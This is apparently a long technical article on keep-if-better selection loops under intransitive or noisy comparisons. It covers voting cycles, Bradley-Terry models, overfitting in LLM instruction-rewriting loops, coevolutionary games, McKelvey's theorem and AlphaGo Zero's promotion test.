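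The survivor is always in the top cycle, because the first member to appear beats whatever the loop holds, and then only another member can replace it. A Condorcet winner therefore survives wherever it is in the list. Without one, the order decides which member survives. In a cycle of three, the last of the three on the list always wins. In larger top cycles, every member wins under some order, but neither of the first two members to appear can survive, because one loses to the other and some later member beats the one that is left.

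The four candidates in the record above can come in 24 orders. Candidate a survives in 10 of them, b and d in 6 each, and c in 2. For c to win, a and b must come first, in either order, then d, then c. Coming last helps c but is not enough, since a survives in the order b, d, a, c.

Miller's political example is a 1950s US federal bill to fund education. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools.

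| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats | original bill | no bill | amended bill |
| Republicans | no bill | amended bill | original bill |

No group had a majority, so the amended bill beat the original, the original beat no bill, and no bill beat the amended one. Congress voted on the amendment first and then on the bill, so "no bill" was compared last and won. Historians have disputed many supposed cycles in politics, but this example shows how a fixed voting order can decide the outcome even when nobody chose it for that purpose.

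A single pass can't reveal a cycle. With ten candidates, it makes only nine of the 45 possible comparisons and never compares a loser again. The accepted changes look the same as they would if each had raised a score. Even a Condorcet winner can be identified as one only if it is in the first comparison, because otherwise it is never compared with the candidates that lost before it entered.

### How common large top cycles are

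The guarantee that the loop ends in the top cycle is useful only if the top cycle excludes at least one candidate. If a coin flip decides each pair, the top cycle usually contains every candidate once there are more than a few. Each of n candidates then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of beating all the others, and at most one can do so, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. Moon and Moser (1962), in *Almost All Tournaments Are Irreducible*, give a formula for the chance that the top cycle contains every candidate.

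| Candidates | Chance of a Condorcet winner | Chance that everyone is in the top cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 31% | 53% |
| 8 | 6% | 88% |
| 10 | 2% | 96% |

Coin flips are an unrealistic model because strong candidates usually beat weak ones, but even rare upsets can make the top cycle likely to contain everyone in a large set. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (Saile and Suksompong, 2018) lets each pair have its own odds and assumes only that the results are independent and that the weaker side always has some minimum chance of winning. If this minimum shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the number of candidates n grows, the probability that the top cycle contains everyone approaches 1. With 1,000 candidates and at least a 2% chance of an upset in every pair, the paper's bound implies that the chance of anyone being left out is at most about 1.5%.

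These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, and real records are more orderly. Saile and Suksompong cite tests on more realistic models and on real data in which most methods of choosing winners ruled out many more candidates than the random model predicts. Miller reports that cycles are rare in elections where voters rank the candidates, and that they seldom involve the top candidates when they do occur. However, a loop may try thousands of candidates, far more than the handful in an election.

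The loop can also spend unequal amounts of time on the candidates in a large top cycle. Suppose ten candidates have a consistent order, except that the tenth beats the first. This exception puts all ten in the top cycle. If the proposer offers them equally often, the loop holds the first for 47% of the time, the second for 26%, the third for 9%, and the tenth for 6%, more than the fourth. So a loop that starts at a random candidate usually makes progress, even though it will keep falling back to the worst one.

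The loop's progress depends on the proposer as well as the comparator. If the proposer offers the tenth candidate in 90% of rounds and each of the others equally often in the rest, the loop holds the best candidate only about 1% of the time.

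## Telling a true cycle from a noisy score

So far the comparator has always given the same verdict on the same pair. When its verdicts vary, chance alone can produce a cycle. If three candidates are equally good and a coin flip decides each pair, the three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, so one round gives a cycle a quarter of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses this baseline to test whether female fish choosing among three males were consistent more than three-quarters of the time.

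If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with probability 60%, one round of the three comparisons gives a circular result 28% of the time. If every comparison were a coin flip, the figure would be 25%. A single circular result is therefore almost no evidence of a true cycle.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model of a noisy comparator with one score behind it is the Bradley-Terry model. Each candidate x has a positive strength w(x), and

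P(y beats x) = w(y) / (w(x) + w(y))

In the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate twice as strong as its rival has a two-in-three chance of beating it. A candidate's score is the logarithm of its strength, and the win probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, but Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that Zermelo had proposed it independently in 1929.

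Fitted scores can disagree with the result of a direct comparison. Cattelan fits a closely related model to the choices of 303 Vienna students among six foreign universities. The scores put Barcelona just ahead of St. Gallen, although St. Gallen won their direct comparison by 144 votes to 134. Chance could easily produce a gap of ten votes out of 278.

### How a noisy loop moves

Take a loop that decides each round on a single Bradley-Terry contest. Its proposer is symmetric, which means that it offers y when x is the incumbent as often as it offers x when y is the incumbent. Call this probability q. If the loop's share of time at each candidate is proportional to that candidate's strength, then its rate of moving from x to y is proportional to

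w(x) · q · w(y) / (w(x) + w(y))

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so the loop moves from x to y as often as from y to x, and each candidate's share of time stays constant. In the long run, the loop holds each candidate for a share of time proportional to its strength, with no net flow around any triple.

Sanborn and Griffiths used this result in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* to study how people picture categories. Volunteers learned to recognise fish from a fish farm, whose heights clustered around an average. They then repeatedly chose between the current fish and a variation of it. The average height of the fish they kept was close to the average they had learned, though the heights tended to vary more.

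A noisy loop therefore samples candidates rather than settling on the best one, even when a valid score exists. For example, one candidate might have strength 10 and 1,000 others strength 1, all offered equally often. The strong candidate wins 91% of its contests, but the loop holds it only about 1% of the time because there are so many weak candidates. More decisive verdicts increase that share. If the win probabilities follow the cubes of the strengths, the strong candidate wins 99.9% of its contests and the loop holds it about half the time.

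The table compares two loops over 2,100 rounds. In one, A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 4. In the other, they form the 60% cycle. In both loops, the proposer offers the two other candidates equally often.

| Change | Average number with one score | Average number in the true cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 100 | 210 |
| B to A | 100 | 140 |
| B to C | 200 | 210 |
| C to B | 200 | 140 |
| C to A | 120 | 210 |
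| A to C | 120 | 140 |

With one score, the loop accepts 840 changes, and half of them replace a stronger candidate with a weaker one. In the true cycle, it accepts 1,050 changes and makes 70 more laps from A to B to C than in reverse. The share of time the loop spends on each candidate would not reveal this cycle, because each gets a third, as three equal candidates would.

A small net flow does not prove a cycle, though. The exact balance between the two directions depends on the Bradley-Terry formula. If a best-of-three match decides each round between candidates of strengths 1, 2 and 4, laps in one direction are about 6% more common than in the other. In the 60% cycle, they are more than three times as common. The proposer can also cause circulation, for example by mostly offering B after A, C after B, and A after C.

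### Testing old incumbents against each other

It is often impossible to tell from a real loop's log whether there is a cycle. If every challenger is new and is compared only with the current incumbent, the compared pairs never form a closed loop, so scores can fit any margins perfectly. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their test for cyclic structure can't detect anything in such a record. To check for a cycle, someone has to go back to old incumbents and compare them directly.

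They also have to compare each pair many times. With 100 contests between equal candidates, chance typically moves the win rate about 5 percentage points away from 50%, so a 60% win rate is two standard errors from even. The three dice have win probabilities of 5/9, which takes about 320 rolls per pair to put two standard errors from even. But repetition alone does not remove false cycles. If three candidates are exactly equal, the majority winners still form a cycle a quarter of the time after 101 contests per pair. More contests only make the margins in win rate smaller, so testers have to look at the size of the margins as well as their direction.

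A comparator without randomness would give the same answer 100 times, so the tester has to vary something that should not matter, such as the wording of the question or, more importantly, the order of presentation. If three texts are equally good but a judge always prefers whichever of two it reads second, a loop that always shows the challenger second will let every challenger win. Asking in both orders and averaging gives 50% for each pair. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight language-model judges gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31% of the time when the order was swapped.

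Three conditions help to interpret the win probabilities once they are known well enough. Suppose B beats A and C beats B, each at least half the time.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires C to beat A at least half the time. A true cycle violates it.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires C to beat A at least as often as B beats A and as C beats B. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies it.
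- **The mixture condition** applies to a judge who switches at random between several consistent orderings. Any one ordering can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so the three win probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2.

| B beats A | C beats B | C beats A | Strong | Weak | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 80% | holds | holds | possible |
| 99% | 99% | 51% | fails | holds | impossible |
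| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | fails | possible |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | fails | fails | impossible |

If a loop repeated each comparison until it was clear which side wins more often, it would cycle only in the last two rows. Comparisons that fail the strong condition can't fit a Bradley-Terry score, but they may still have a consistent order. For example, one automated judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) met the weak condition in 98% of triples and the strong condition in 80%.

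Noisy estimates will sometimes violate each of these conditions, so counting violations is not enough. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, make this objection to an earlier brain-imaging study, which classified people by a descriptive index that was not based on a model of choice. Singh and Davidov's test is based on such a model. It adds up the squared circular parts from HodgeRank, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons, and compares the total with what noise alone would produce. In simulations, this detected cyclic structure much better than the classical method of counting circular triples.

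### Failure without a cycle

Noise can ruin a keep-if-better loop even when no cycle exists. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a small selection set, reused throughout the run, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

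Their pre-registered study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each design. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school maths problems. With 16 selection items, the loop's final score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the combination. With 256 items, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, loops with 16 items showed an apparent gain of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

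The overstatement is a winner's curse. The version with the best measured score was usually lucky on those items, and the problem is worse when few versions are really better. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every proposal on the held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite was harmful in every setting. The loops rejected most of the harmful rewrites, but in the pre-registered runs with 16 items, 19 of the 69 changes they accepted lowered held-out accuracy.

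Hu and Tang tried rules that demand stronger evidence before accepting a change, but none beat greedy acceptance, which takes the best-scoring version whenever it is ahead. With 16 items, a standard significance test accepted only three changes in 16 runs on question classification, and it missed 7 points of real improvement with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one. Another rule picked the best version on half the items and required it to win on the other half too. It ended 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average, and a rule that estimated the true gain from pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind. Neither of these two average differences was statistically clear, so they show no benefit from the rules but are only weak evidence of harm.

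Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the selection set may make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. A lucky incumbent has an inflated score, which a challenger without the same luck has to beat.

None of this involves a cycle, because each instruction has one true accuracy, and accuracies can be ranked. The loop's score on the fixed selection set is even a potential, since it rises with every accepted change. The loop maximises that score, but a score based on 16 items is a poor guide to accuracy.

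Drawing new items each generation removes this potential, and the loop can then get steadily worse. If every rewrite lowers true accuracy by 2 points and the loop accepts one in 20% of generations, then over 50 generations it accepts ten rewrites and loses 20 points, though each accepted rewrite looked like a gain. As in a cycle, the last version can lose to the first even though each version beat the one before. Repeating the accepted comparisons on plenty of fresh data tells the two apart. In a true cycle, the newer version wins again at each step, whereas in a noisy decline it usually loses.

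A check that needs fewer evaluations can at least correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late incumbent on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search budget with 16 items. The check removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Where true cycles come from

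True cycles need some reason why one score can't describe the candidates. A common reason is that the comparator combines several criteria by majority, as in Condorcet's paradox, where voters with consistent rankings produce a circular result. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat evaluation metrics as the voters. Their data come from MMLU, a set of exam questions for language models in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models had these results:

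| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The models are compared on accuracy, time and output length, with shorter times and outputs counted as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A loop that kept whichever model was ahead on two of the three metrics could go around this cycle forever, and repeating the comparison with the same numbers would produce the same cycle.

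Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if even one of about 30,000 combinations of three models (from 22) and three metrics (from six) produced a cycle, so the result doesn't show that most comparisons are cyclic. In a separate analysis of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority verdicts were transitive 94% of the time. They were always transitive when all three metrics measured accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. So a loop is most at risk when its metrics conflict. A fixed weighted sum of the metrics would remove the cycles, but someone would have to decide how much accuracy to trade for a second of running time.

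A single judge can also produce a cycle if the deciding criterion varies from pair to pair. The judge who looked at cost only when safety was exactly equal was consistent, but a judge who ignores small differences may not be. Suppose an editor prefers the clearer of two texts unless it has at least two more errors. Text A has no errors, B is clearer but has one, and C is clearer still but has two. The editor prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If the proposer adds only one error at a time, the editor never compares C with A. The loop then doesn't cycle, but it can keep accepting clearer texts with more and more errors.

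Particular match-ups can have the same effect in contests. A basketball team's defence may work well against one opponent's style and badly against another's, so no single rating predicts all its results. Singh and Davidov found persistent cyclic structure among NBA teams.

Finally, a judge may switch between several consistent orderings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all cases, violations of strong transitivity were larger than a single score with independent noise could explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. One model chose to sacrifice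 a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ordering of the items. In most cases, the mixture predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did. The orderings can reflect different values or confusion about facts. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two orderings with weights of 29% and 12% placed Denver third among 50 US cities by population, while the ordering with the most weight placed it 41st. One ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. The researchers acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could produce similar patterns, and they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

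If a judge switches orderings, the loop's behaviour depends on when the switch happens. For example, a judge might be equally likely to use any of three orderings: A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B. If the judge picks a new ordering at random for every comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and the loop keeps cycling among them. If the judge keeps one ordering for the whole run, the loop reaches the top candidate in that ordering and stays there, though another run may end at a different candidate.

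## What the loop does when candidates vary continuously

So far the candidates have come from a finite list, but many loops adjust numbers that can take any value, such as the weights of a neural network. A random proposer almost never offers exactly the same candidate twice, so the loop almost never returns exactly to its starting point, as it does in rock, paper, scissors. It can still return to similar candidates or get steadily worse. Which happens depends mostly on the average of the changes it accepts.

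### The intransitive numbers game

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, invented three games in which each candidate is a number or a list of numbers, and higher numbers are better. These games are useful because researchers know which candidate is really better and can check the results of contests against that. In applications such as robotics, true quality is difficult or impossible to calculate, according to *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014).

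In the intransitive game, the rule compares two points only on the coordinate where they are closer, and the point with the higher value there wins. Suppose the loop starts at (0, 0) and the proposer offers (1, −2). The points differ by 1 on the first coordinate and by 2 on the second, so only the first counts, and (1, −2) wins. The proposer then offers (−1, −1), which differs from (1, −2) by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second, so only the second counts, and (−1, −1) wins. After two accepted changes, the loop's current point is lower on both coordinates than its starting point. If the proposer now offers (0, 0), that point wins on either coordinate and completes a cycle.

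A point that is higher on both coordinates always wins. But when each point is higher on one coordinate, the point with the lower total wins, because the rule counts only the smaller difference.

Noble's university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes Watson and Pollack's simulations, in which two populations of 25 individuals evolved against each other. In the simplest version, each individual was one number from 0 to 100 and met 15 opponents from the other population, and both populations reached the maximum. With ten numbers per individual and the closest-coordinate rule, true quality sometimes fell, and Noble says random drift does not explain the fall. Selection was favouring individuals that won their contests but had lower true quality.

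These games had another problem besides cycles. When the coordinate with the largest difference decided the contest, the populations specialised in a few coordinates at a time and neglected the rest. Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, call this focusing. They found in experiments that focusing in games without cycles can do more harm than intransitivity does.

### The average accepted change

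In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals worked out what a keep-if-better loop does in games like this when each candidate is a pair of numbers. Their proposer draws each challenger uniformly from a disc of radius 1 around the incumbent. Wherever the incumbent is, whether the challenger wins depends only on how it differs from the incumbent.

The first step is to find all the changes that win. In the intransitive numbers game they fill half the disc:

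- the whole quarter in which both numbers rise
- an eighth in which the second number rises and the first falls by more
- an eighth in which the first number rises and the second falls by more

The centre of mass of this winning region is the average accepted change. Here it is about +0.124 for each number.

The accepted changes are independent draws from the same region. After n of them, the loop has moved on average by n times the region's centre of mass, while the scatter around that average grows only with √n. After 100 accepted changes, each number has risen by about 12 on average, with a scatter of 5. After 10,000, the average rise is about 1,240 and the scatter is 48.

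Funes and Pujals prove that the position of the centre of mass decides the loop's long-run behaviour.

| Centre of mass | How the loop moves | Chance that the starting candidate beats the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| In the winning region | Steady drift | Approaches 0 |
| In the losing region | Steady drift | Approaches 100% |
| On the border between them | Steady drift | Approaches 50% |
| At zero | Random walk | Never dies out |

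The drift's speed is proportional to the distance of the centre of mass from zero. Unless the drift points into the winning region, early incumbents keep beating later ones forever. Funes and Pujals call this the Red Queen property, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in the same place.

### Why the numbers game still makes progress

In the intransitive numbers game (first row of the table), accepted changes raise both numbers equally on average, and a challenger that is higher on both always wins. The starting point still beats the incumbent in about one run in six after 25 accepted changes, but in only about 1% of runs after 100.

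The proposer is equally likely to raise or lower each coordinate. A challenger wins only if it is higher on the coordinate that decides the contest, and the other coordinate has no effect on the result. Each win therefore raises the deciding coordinate and leaves the other unchanged on average.

This game has no potential, and half of the accepted changes lower the total of the two numbers. Those changes lower it by 0.35 on average, while the other half raise it by 0.85, so the total rises by about 0.25 per accepted change. If the point with the higher total always won, the total would rise by about 0.60. The cyclic rule therefore slows the loop by more than half but does not stop it.

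The margin of safety shrinks as the number of coordinates grows, because the loop checks only one of them. Suppose each coordinate changes independently by a random amount between −1 and 1. The total rises by 0.33 per accepted change with two coordinates, but by only 0.09 with ten. With ten coordinates, it takes about 400 accepted changes for the average gain to match the random scatter.

A biased proposer can reverse the drift. Suppose the sizes of the changes stay the same, but each number is more likely to fall than to rise. With two numbers, the total keeps rising on average until 75% of the proposed changes are downward. With ten numbers, the total starts to fall on average once that share passes about 51%, because nine of the ten go unchecked in every contest. Real proposers can have such a bias, as in Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten instructions. A downward bias may also have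 contributed to the decline in Watson and Pollack's simulations, because a number near the top of a fixed scale has more room to fall than to rise.

### Balanced and deceptive games

Other rules can make the loop fail even with an unbiased proposer. Suppose a challenger wins if it lies to the right of the incumbent, unless it is within 15 degrees of straight right, where it loses. For the same candidate to win when the two swap roles, a challenger to the left must lose, unless it is within 15 degrees of straight left, where it must win.

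Most winning challengers are then to the upper or lower right of the incumbent. The upward and downward parts cancel, so the average accepted change points straight right, even though challengers directly to the right lose. The loop drifts right by about 0.2 per accepted change. After 100 changes, the starting candidate beats the incumbent in about 70% of runs, and after 1,000, in more than 99%. Funes and Pujals call this type of game deceiving and describe it as the worst kind of intransitivity.

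If we widen the two exceptions from 15 degrees to 30, the winning region becomes three equal slices, evenly spaced around the incumbent. The accepted steps then average to zero, so the loop does a random walk. After 10,000 accepted changes it is typically about 70 units from where it started, whereas the numbers game would have taken it about 1,760. A random walk in two dimensions also keeps returning arbitrarily close to every point it has visited. Larger populations do not help here.

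Funes and Pujals point out that a perfectly balanced game has probability zero among all possible games, so almost every loop of this type drifts in some direction. But a nearly balanced game can look perfectly balanced for a long time. With exceptions of 29 degrees, the drift takes about 1,500 accepted changes to become as large as the random scatter.

### When the winning changes depend on the incumbent

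The theorem assumes that the same changes win everywhere. Funes and Pujals argue that their analysis is more general, because any intransitive comparison with continuous candidates looks like one of these games, with its winning and losing slices, in a small enough neighbourhood. However, the slices can turn as the loop moves, so this local resemblance does not guarantee that the theorem's assumption holds over a whole run.

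For example, suppose y beats x whenever y is less than half a turn anticlockwise from x, as seen from a fixed centre. The winning region around each incumbent is half the disc, as it would be with an ordinary score. The average accepted change is 0.42 units anticlockwise, well inside the winning region. But the anticlockwise direction changes with position around the centre, so a loop that starts 10 units from the centre makes steady local progress yet completes a full circle after about 175 accepted changes.

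In this example the winning half-disc comes from a margin that varies smoothly with the two candidates. For small changes, a smooth margin is nearly proportional to how far the change goes in some favoured direction, so nearby candidates have a nearly consistent order. The exception is around a point where no direction is favoured. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) models populations that settle around such a point under mutation. In that model, the ratio of cyclic to transitive competition does not depend on mutation size, so smaller mutations would not remove the cycles.

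These results describe where the loop heads but give little indication of how long it needs to find a good strategy in an actual game. In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) list cycling among the known failures of coevolution and note that researchers have only recently begun to prove bounds on coevolution's running time.

### A best point where the loop never settles

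In the numbers game on an unlimited plane, there is always a better point. If the numbers have upper limits, a best point can exist. For example, if both must be between 0 and 10, no other point beats (10, 10), and any point lower on both coordinates loses to it. A loop that compared points by the sum of their coordinates would get closer and closer to this corner.

The intransitive loop approaches the corner and then leaves again. Suppose the incumbent is at (9.9, 9.9). The challengers that are higher on both coordinates fit in a square with sides of 0.1. Challengers also win in two strips along the edges, where one coordinate rises by less than 0.1 and the other falls by up to 1. The strips have about 19 times the area of the square, so about 95% of the accepted changes from this point lower the total.

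Funes and Pujals prove that on a bounded, convex set of candidates, a loop with an intransitive rule of this type never settles and in the long run spends some of its time in every region, however small. Some sets also have no best point. If the candidates form a disc, for instance, every point in an intransitive game loses to some point near it.

The loop may still spend a lot of time near the corner. At (9.9, 9.9), only about 6% of the proposer's challengers win, compared with half in the middle of the square, so the loop tends to stay longer. The result also depends on the numbers being continuous. If they are whole numbers, a random proposer can hit (10, 10) exactly, and a loop that rejects ties stops there. Funes and Pujals suggest that a proposer might avoid the problem by making smaller changes near the boundary, as some evolutionary algorithms do.

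### McKelvey's theorem

Majority comparisons can allow much longer detours. Suppose three judges compare designs that have two adjustable settings. Each judge prefers the design closer to their own ideal, and the majority decides. The judges could also be three criteria, each measuring distance from a target.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied votes of this kind. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* summarises the theorem as showing that if every design is beaten by some other design, so that there is no equilibrium, then all designs are in the same cycle set. This means that some series of majority wins leads from any design to any other.

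One way to build such a path is to reflect the incumbent across the line through two judges' ideals, which leaves its distance from both ideals unchanged. If we then move the reflected point slightly towards the line, both judges prefer it to the incumbent, however much the third judge dislikes it.

Suppose the ideals of A, B and C are at (0, 0), (40, 0) and (0, 30), and the loop starts at (10, 10), inside the triangle they form. The table gives each judge's distance from the incumbent.

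| Incumbent | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Judges who preferred the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 22.4 | |
| (21, 25) | 32.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 | B and C |
| (21, −24) | 31.9 | 30.6 | 57.9 | A and B |
| (−20, −24) | 31.2 | 64.6 | 57.6 | A and C |
| (46, 64) | 78.8 | 64.3 | 57.2 | B and C |

After four accepted changes, all three judges are much worse off than at the start. Each change moved the incumbent slightly closer to two judges' ideals and much further from the third's. More reflections in the same order would take the incumbent as far out as we like. Once it is far enough out, all three judges prefer any chosen destination to it, so the loop can reach that destination with one more accepted change.

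The exception is when an equilibrium exists. If the three judges' ideals lie on one line, the middle judge's ideal beats every other design, but moving that ideal off the line by any amount destroys the equilibrium. With more judges, an equilibrium requires the ideals to balance around a single point, and a small shift in one of them can destroy it.

The 1976 theorem assumes that judges care only about distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to nearly all continuous preferences, as long as no two judges' preferences coincide locally. Virtually all points are then in the same cycle set, and a series of votes can reach even outcomes that every judge considers worse than an available alternative.

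When voters choose among alternatives in a continuous space and there is no equilibrium, Feld and Grofman expect most or all of the alternatives to be in the top cycle (*Borda count in n dimensional issue space*). The guarantee that a loop ends up in the top cycle therefore rules out few or no alternatives in such votes.

### Random and chosen challengers

McKelvey's theorem says that a path exists. A random proposer is unlikely to follow it.

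With the same three judges, suppose the proposer makes only small random changes. When the incumbent is well outside the triangle, all three ideals lie in roughly the same direction from it. A small change then wins if it brings the incumbent closer to the ideal whose direction lies between the other two. The winning changes fill the half of the disc of possible changes that faces that ideal, so the loop moves towards the triangle on average.

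Inside the triangle, the ideals lie in different directions and the winning region splits into three slices, one for each pair of judges. At the centre of an equilateral triangle, the slices are equal and evenly spaced, as in the balanced game, so the average accepted change is zero. A random loop therefore wanders among the ideals and tends to return if it leaves the triangle.

Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, reach a similar conclusion about committees. They use the yolk, which is the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has at least half of the ideals on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. In the example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with radius 10 and centre (10, 10). They find that moving a vote towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, and that plausible voting processes will probably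 end in the central area.

The yolk also limits how fast anyone can steer the incumbent outwards, because one majority win can move it at most twice the yolk's radius further from the yolk's centre. The path in the table ended about 65 units out, so it needed at least four accepted changes, and it used exactly four. If the ideals were nearly on a line and the yolk had a radius of 1, the same distance would take at least 33 changes.

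In the numbers game, the outcome depends heavily on the choice of challengers. Suppose the proposer keeps alternating the two changes from the first example, adding (1, −2) and then (−2, 1). Both always win, and each pair lowers both numbers by 1, so a loop that starts at (0, 0) is at (−50, −50) after 100 accepted changes. If the proposer instead chose changes at random, none longer than these, each number would average about 28, with a typical scatter of 11.

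Someone who controls the proposer can therefore steer the loop deliberately without touching the comparator.

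## When the test is a contest: self-play and competing populations

The previous section used invented games with rules simple enough that one can work out when a loop would go in circles. For real contests, researchers have to run the matches and count the results. They have done this for board games, the video game StarCraft II and laboratory yeast, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the cycles they report than for others.

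### AlphaGo Zero's promotion gate

In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and a keep-if-better test decided which version played the training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest version played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55%, it became the new best version and took over playing the training games.

DeepMind set the threshold above 50% to keep out lucky challengers. If the games are independent, a challenger as strong as the incumbent wins more than 220 out of 400 about 2% of the time. A challenger with a true win rate of 52% passes about 10% of the time, and one with 55% passes about half the time. The gate therefore keeps out many small real improvements along with the false ones, as the stricter tests in the backgammon experiment did, and it does not rule out cycles.

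AlphaGo Zero was not quite a keep-if-better loop, because training continued from a version's weights even when that version failed the test. A failed version was not used to generate training games, but the next challenger was still a variation of it rather than of the incumbent.

DeepMind dropped the test in its next program, AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually and always plays its training games with the latest weights. It won 60 out of 100 games of Go against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match shows that a program can become very strong through self-play without checking that each version beats the last. It does not isolate the effect of dropping the test, because the programs also differed in other ways, such as whether training used the Go board's symmetries.

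Silver and colleagues plot AlphaZero's progress in Elo ratings, which give each player a single score. A rising Elo curve therefore does not rule out cycles among the versions.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on an assumption: a player that beats the latest opponent will also beat all the earlier ones. Their disc game is a simple case where this fails. Each player is a point in a disc, and the margin of v = (v₁, v₂) over w = (w₁, w₂) is

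v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

So v beats w if v lies less than half a turn clockwise from w, much as in the previous section's example of a loop that circles a fixed centre. Three points evenly spaced around the centre beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and moving them outwards increases the winning margins. Every player's average margin against the whole disc is zero, so if we split the margins into a score and a circular part, the score is zero for every player.

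Self-play can spiral outwards here, which is worse than going in circles. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and the first player is 0.1 from the centre. Each round of training moves the player by 0.1 in whichever direction most increases its margin over its current self. That direction is always clockwise, at right angles to the line from the centre, so the player also moves slightly outwards each time. Every new player beats the one before it, but the sixth new player loses narrowly to the original. After 99 rounds, the player has gone almost three times around the centre and reached the edge.

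A player at the centre would tie with everyone. The further a player is from the centre, the larger the margin of its worst defeat. That margin is 0.1 for the original player and 1 for the player at the edge, so 99 successive improvements have made the player ten times as exploitable.

### Spinning tops

Real games combine the cycling of a disc game with differences in overall strength. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people play for fun share the shape of a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling among players of similar strength. The shape is narrow at the upper end because there are few ways to play extremely well, and narrow at the lower end because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where many styles are about equally good overall and each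 loses to some of the others.

Their argument includes a proof that very long cycles exist in games with many moves. Suppose that each player can use its opening moves to spell out an identification number while both a win and a loss are still possible. We can then write any table of results, including one that forms a single long cycle, and have every player spell out its number, read its opponent's, look up who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. In Go, if each player uses half the board for these signals, this gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players. The construction works even in tic-tac-toe, for any table of 47 players.

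These players lose on purpose when the table requires it. People and programs trained to win don't normally do this, so the proof shows that a game contains huge cycles but not that a keep-if-better loop would ever run into one.

To measure the shape of actual games, Czarnecki and colleagues sort players into Nash clusters. They first find a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of players that no single player beats on average. The players with a positive probability in this mixture form the top cluster. They then remove these players, find a Nash equilibrium among the rest, and repeat until no one is left. When there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads the probability most evenly. The clusters' order measures strength and their sizes measure cycling. If a score decides every contest and there are no ties, each cluster contains one player.

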